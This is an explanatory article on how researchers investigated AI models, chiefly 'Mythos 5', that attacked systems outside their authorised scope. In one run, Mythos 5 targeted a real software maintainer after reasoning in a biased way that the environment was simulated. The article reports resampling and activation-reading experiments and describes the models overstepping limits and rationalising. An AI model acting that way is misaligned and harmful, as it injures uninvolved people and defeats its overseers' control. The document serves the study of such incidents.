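Reading and questioning showed that Mythos 5's statements about its environment were unreliable, but not whether those statements were related to its actions. Researchers can test this by *resampling*, which means running the model again from a chosen point. They edit the text before that point, sample many continuations and count how often the model takes the same action. If Mythos 5 acted because it thought its environment was simulated, evidence that the environment was real should have made it take that action less often.

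Anthropic ran this experiment from a point just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan. Adding signs that the environment was real made the model mention more often that its target might be real, from about 11% of reruns to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of reruns either way. The result was similar at an earlier point, when the model was still exploring. In one rerun, it wrote that what it saw looked real or was a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

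This is good evidence against the simplest version of the July explanation. But the 88% includes hedged remarks, and a model that writes "this may be real, but it is probably a simulation" can still give the simulation as its reason for continuing. The researchers therefore also tried an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet. Mythos 5 then never continued by its original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Statements about reality in the text did affect the model's actions, but only when they were unambiguous. We would expect this from a bias in how the model reads evidence, because such a bias has more effect when the evidence is ambiguous.

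Mythos 5 was also more likely to stop when it had just been reminded which systems were in scope. It stopped in 90% of reruns when a user message with this reminder came immediately before its next action. With one, two or three of the model's own turns in between, the figure fell to 55%, 45% and 40%. Without a reminder, it never stopped. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which the model tends to continue whatever it has been doing.

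If so, the model took this action partly because it had taken the previous ones. A resampled run that starts late in a transcript inherits all the earlier steps, so it can't show what the model would have done from the beginning. In longer reruns, another model has to invent the tool outputs, which may not look like the originals.

The same method gave a different explanation for Opus 4.7. In reruns of the unedited transcript, the model acted on the outside system about 69% of the time. Adding a record showing that the target was an established business left the share almost unchanged at 67%, which makes sense because the model had already called the target real. A notice that access was not permitted lowered the share to 23%, and in nearly all of those reruns the model only read information. An explicit prohibition from the user lowered it to zero. Opus 4.7's actions therefore depended on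 whether they seemed authorised. Someone who looked only at what the two models did might have given the same explanation for both.

### A decision that rarely happened again

The research model eventually recognised the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped. In July, Anthropic gave this as one reason for cautious optimism, because the most recent of the three models had done the right thing unprompted. But when researchers reran the model from the same point for up to ten actions, it stopped in only 5.5% of reruns.

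The explanation that the model stopped because it saw that the company was real is incomplete, since the same name appeared in every rerun and the model usually carried on. But when the researchers replaced the name with a fictitious one, the model never stopped. It always stopped when they began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, and never when they began it with a statement that the internet was simulated. With a neutral opening, it stopped 14% of the time, so inserting text may have had some effect of its own.

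These results suggest that the real name was necessary for the decision but rarely sufficient, and that the outcome depended on whether the model's reasoning then reached the right conclusion. Because that reasoning depended partly on random sampling, the activations could help explain the rate of about 5.5%, but not why the original run was one of the exceptions. An investigator could go further by comparing reruns that stopped with reruns that didn't and finding the tokens where they diverged.

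A low rate over ten actions also says little about the long run. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each block of ten actions, the chance of its stopping within 100 actions would be

$$1-0.945^{10}\approx 43\%.$$

If the model's decisions were strongly correlated, so that after carrying on once it would probably do so again, it might continue indefinitely. Anthropic does not know how strongly correlated they were.

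Another edit revealed a cause unrelated to beliefs. The research model's assigned target had gone offline partway through the test, so the model could not complete its task. When researchers changed the instructions to let it end a broken task without penalty, it did so every time within four turns of losing the target. Finding this cause did not require looking at activations, as with the agents that repeated a question because the software had left it out of their prompts.

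### What the activations added

The researchers also looked in Mythos 5's activations for signs of doubt that it had not written down. They used the template lens, which compares an activation with the average activation before a given word. In sentences that called the environment simulated without hedging, words such as "probably" and "perhaps" were elevated at 11.6% of token positions, compared with 8.2% in a matched control. The difference is small, and a single word like "perhaps" doesn't show what the uncertainty was about.

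Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) turn activations into sentences. The model explicitly referred to the environment as simulated in 234 actions, and in 44 of these (19%), the NLA output signaled that the environment was real. The surrounding text did not contain the word "real" or question the simulation, so the NLA was not simply repeating that text.

Anthropic calls this evidence weak and inconclusive on its own, partly because NLA explanations are known to contain made-up details. The NLA may also have inferred "real" itself from tool outputs encoded in the activations, as separate instances of Mythos 5 did when shown those outputs. The word is also ambiguous, since one published NLA explanation describes a web page that had just loaded as "real", which could mean only that the page worked.

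The 19% would be easier to interpret if we knew how often the same signal appears when a model correctly calls its environment simulated. Even a reliable signal would not show that the model used the information.

Some NLA explanations seemed to describe the model as rationalising, with phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic examined 2,430 replies in which Mythos 5, answering follow-up questions, called its actions harmless and its environment simulated. It counted a signal as stable if at least three of five NLA samples marked ten or more tokens in the reply as rationalisation. Only 103 replies, about 4%, met this standard.

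The company says these phrases also have a harmless reading. The model was writing an argument that its environment was simulated, and it would probably have continued its task afterwards. An NLA could have described this as building a justification just by summarising the text, without access to a hidden motive.

In the research model, the signal was stable in 10 of 210 replies in which the model said it would not act against a real target but continued anyway. It was stable in none of the comparison replies, in which the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. This difference doesn't rule out the harmless reading, because the comparison replies contained no argument for continuing that an NLA could describe. Replies in which the model correctly argues that a test is simulated would make a more informative comparison.

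Anthropic trusts the chain of thought and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them, and is less certain about resampling and activations. This ranking is debatable when the model's own statements are in question. The strongest evidence for bias comes from two comparisons that don't require the model to describe itself honestly. The model judged the same evidence differently in and out of context, and it didn't change course when the evidence changed. Language models graded most of the outputs, and researchers couldn't check every grade, but a grader that was too strict or too lenient would probably have affected both sides of each comparison. The activation readings support the same conclusion but add little evidence.

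### The search for a cause in training

None of this explains where the bias came from. Anthropic examined its training data and earlier models and found no single root cause. Milder forms appeared during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. For instance, a model might treat breaking a rule as acceptable because the tests wouldn't check for it. A classifier flagged 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes early in this stage, 1.7% midway and 2.0% late.

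Since the rate did not rise, Anthropic infers that the training tasks did not directly reward biased reasoning. That is reasonable for the mild forms, but it is unclear how closely those relate to what happened in the incident. A tendency that was already present at the start of this stage could have come from earlier training. Adding more tasks designed to teach good conduct reduced biased reasoning on a separate test, but this doesn't show that a shortage of such tasks caused the problem.

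Unlike in the case of the Russian replies, the activation readings did not point to a specific error in the training data.

### The same model in a British test

A separate incident allowed another organisation to study similar behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access during a test. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions beyond the intended scope that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the most serious run, it targeted the maintainer of a software project, a real person with no connection to the test, whom it called a "persona".

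*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, October 23, 2026) compared what the model did with what it said when asked. The researchers took a summary of the model's work up to a key moment and added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was real and unrelated to the test. They then either let the model continue in a simulated environment or asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope of the test.

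After about four additions to the summary, Mythos 5 said more often than not that continuing would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16 additions, it still continued in every sample. When the researchers also added a section with an instruction not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 samples. The original summary described the maintainer as part of the test, so the edited version contradicted itself, which may explain some of this persistence. The model still had enough information to answer a direct question correctly.

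Information that a model uses to answer a question need not guide its other behaviour, as the experiment with the Spanish passage also showed. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training in good conduct may have generalised better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. Testing this would require detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model.

Six of the seven models the researchers compared, including two from OpenAI, often continued in situations where they answered, when asked, that continuing would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between answers and behaviour was clear in just three Claude models. The researchers excluded an eighth model, GPT-6 Astra, from this comparison because it too often identified the environment as simulated.

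Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 kinds of argument they considered clearly invalid and counted how often each model used them. For example, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained an instruction file for Claude, but a human who used Claude for coding would have such a file too. Mythos 5 made more of these arguments than any other model tested. All the invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Random mistakes would probably have gone both ways, so this pattern is good evidence of bias.

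The two organisations shared transcripts and discussed their findings, so their studies are not fully independent. METR, which evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents for an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts and to employees who may share confidential information. UK AISI is also sharing its transcripts with METR. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript from its own incident, so anyone can check how Anthropic interpreted the model's reasoning. Outsiders can't check the activation readings in the same way because the model's weights are not public.

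### Which methods laboratories now try first

Anthropic mainly used NLAs and the template lens, not attribution graphs, to read activations in these investigations. One likely reason is that each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, while a graph explains only one token.

The choice also reflects a wider change of priorities. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 1, 2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced that Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. They recommend starting with the simplest methods, such as changing the prompt, reading the chain of thought, steering, or training a simple classifier on activations, and using more complex methods only if these fail.

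Nanda and colleagues were disappointed by the progress of the more ambitious work, including their own. Most existing techniques work poorly on large models that write long chains of thought and use tools. Sparse autoencoders still leave substantial errors, and ablation results are hard to interpret because other components compensate for the one removed. Nanda and colleagues still consider sparse autoencoders useful for finding things nobody thought to look for, but simpler methods tend to work better when researchers already know which concept they want to study.

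The main example is a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour. The model had become good at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of prompts to derive a direction associated with being tested. When they subtracted it from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They could correct the test without understanding much about how the model recognised it.

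In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes explaining a suspicious action as a tractable problem for interpretability. For example, if a model inserted a serious security flaw into important code, investigators would need to show whether it had merely been confused. The Mythos 5 case suggests that this can be difficult even with full access to the model. Anthropic found strong evidence that the model's reasoning was biased, but could not settle whether its stated confidence was genuine.

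Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on December 3, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to focus mainly on breaking models into understandable components and describing how they interact. Over the past year, it has shifted towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason Lindsey gives is incident investigation, which often depends on knowing what a model was "thinking" when it acted or which parts of its context drove the decision.

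One objection to this shift is that quick methods may depend on knowledge that only slower research can provide. The activation evidence about Mythos 5 was weak partly because nobody can yet reliably check an NLA's description of a model's reasoning against the underlying computation, and understanding that computation better would help. Nanda and colleagues still consider ambitious reverse-engineering one of several approaches worth trying, but they think researchers should judge it by how well it helps with practical tasks.
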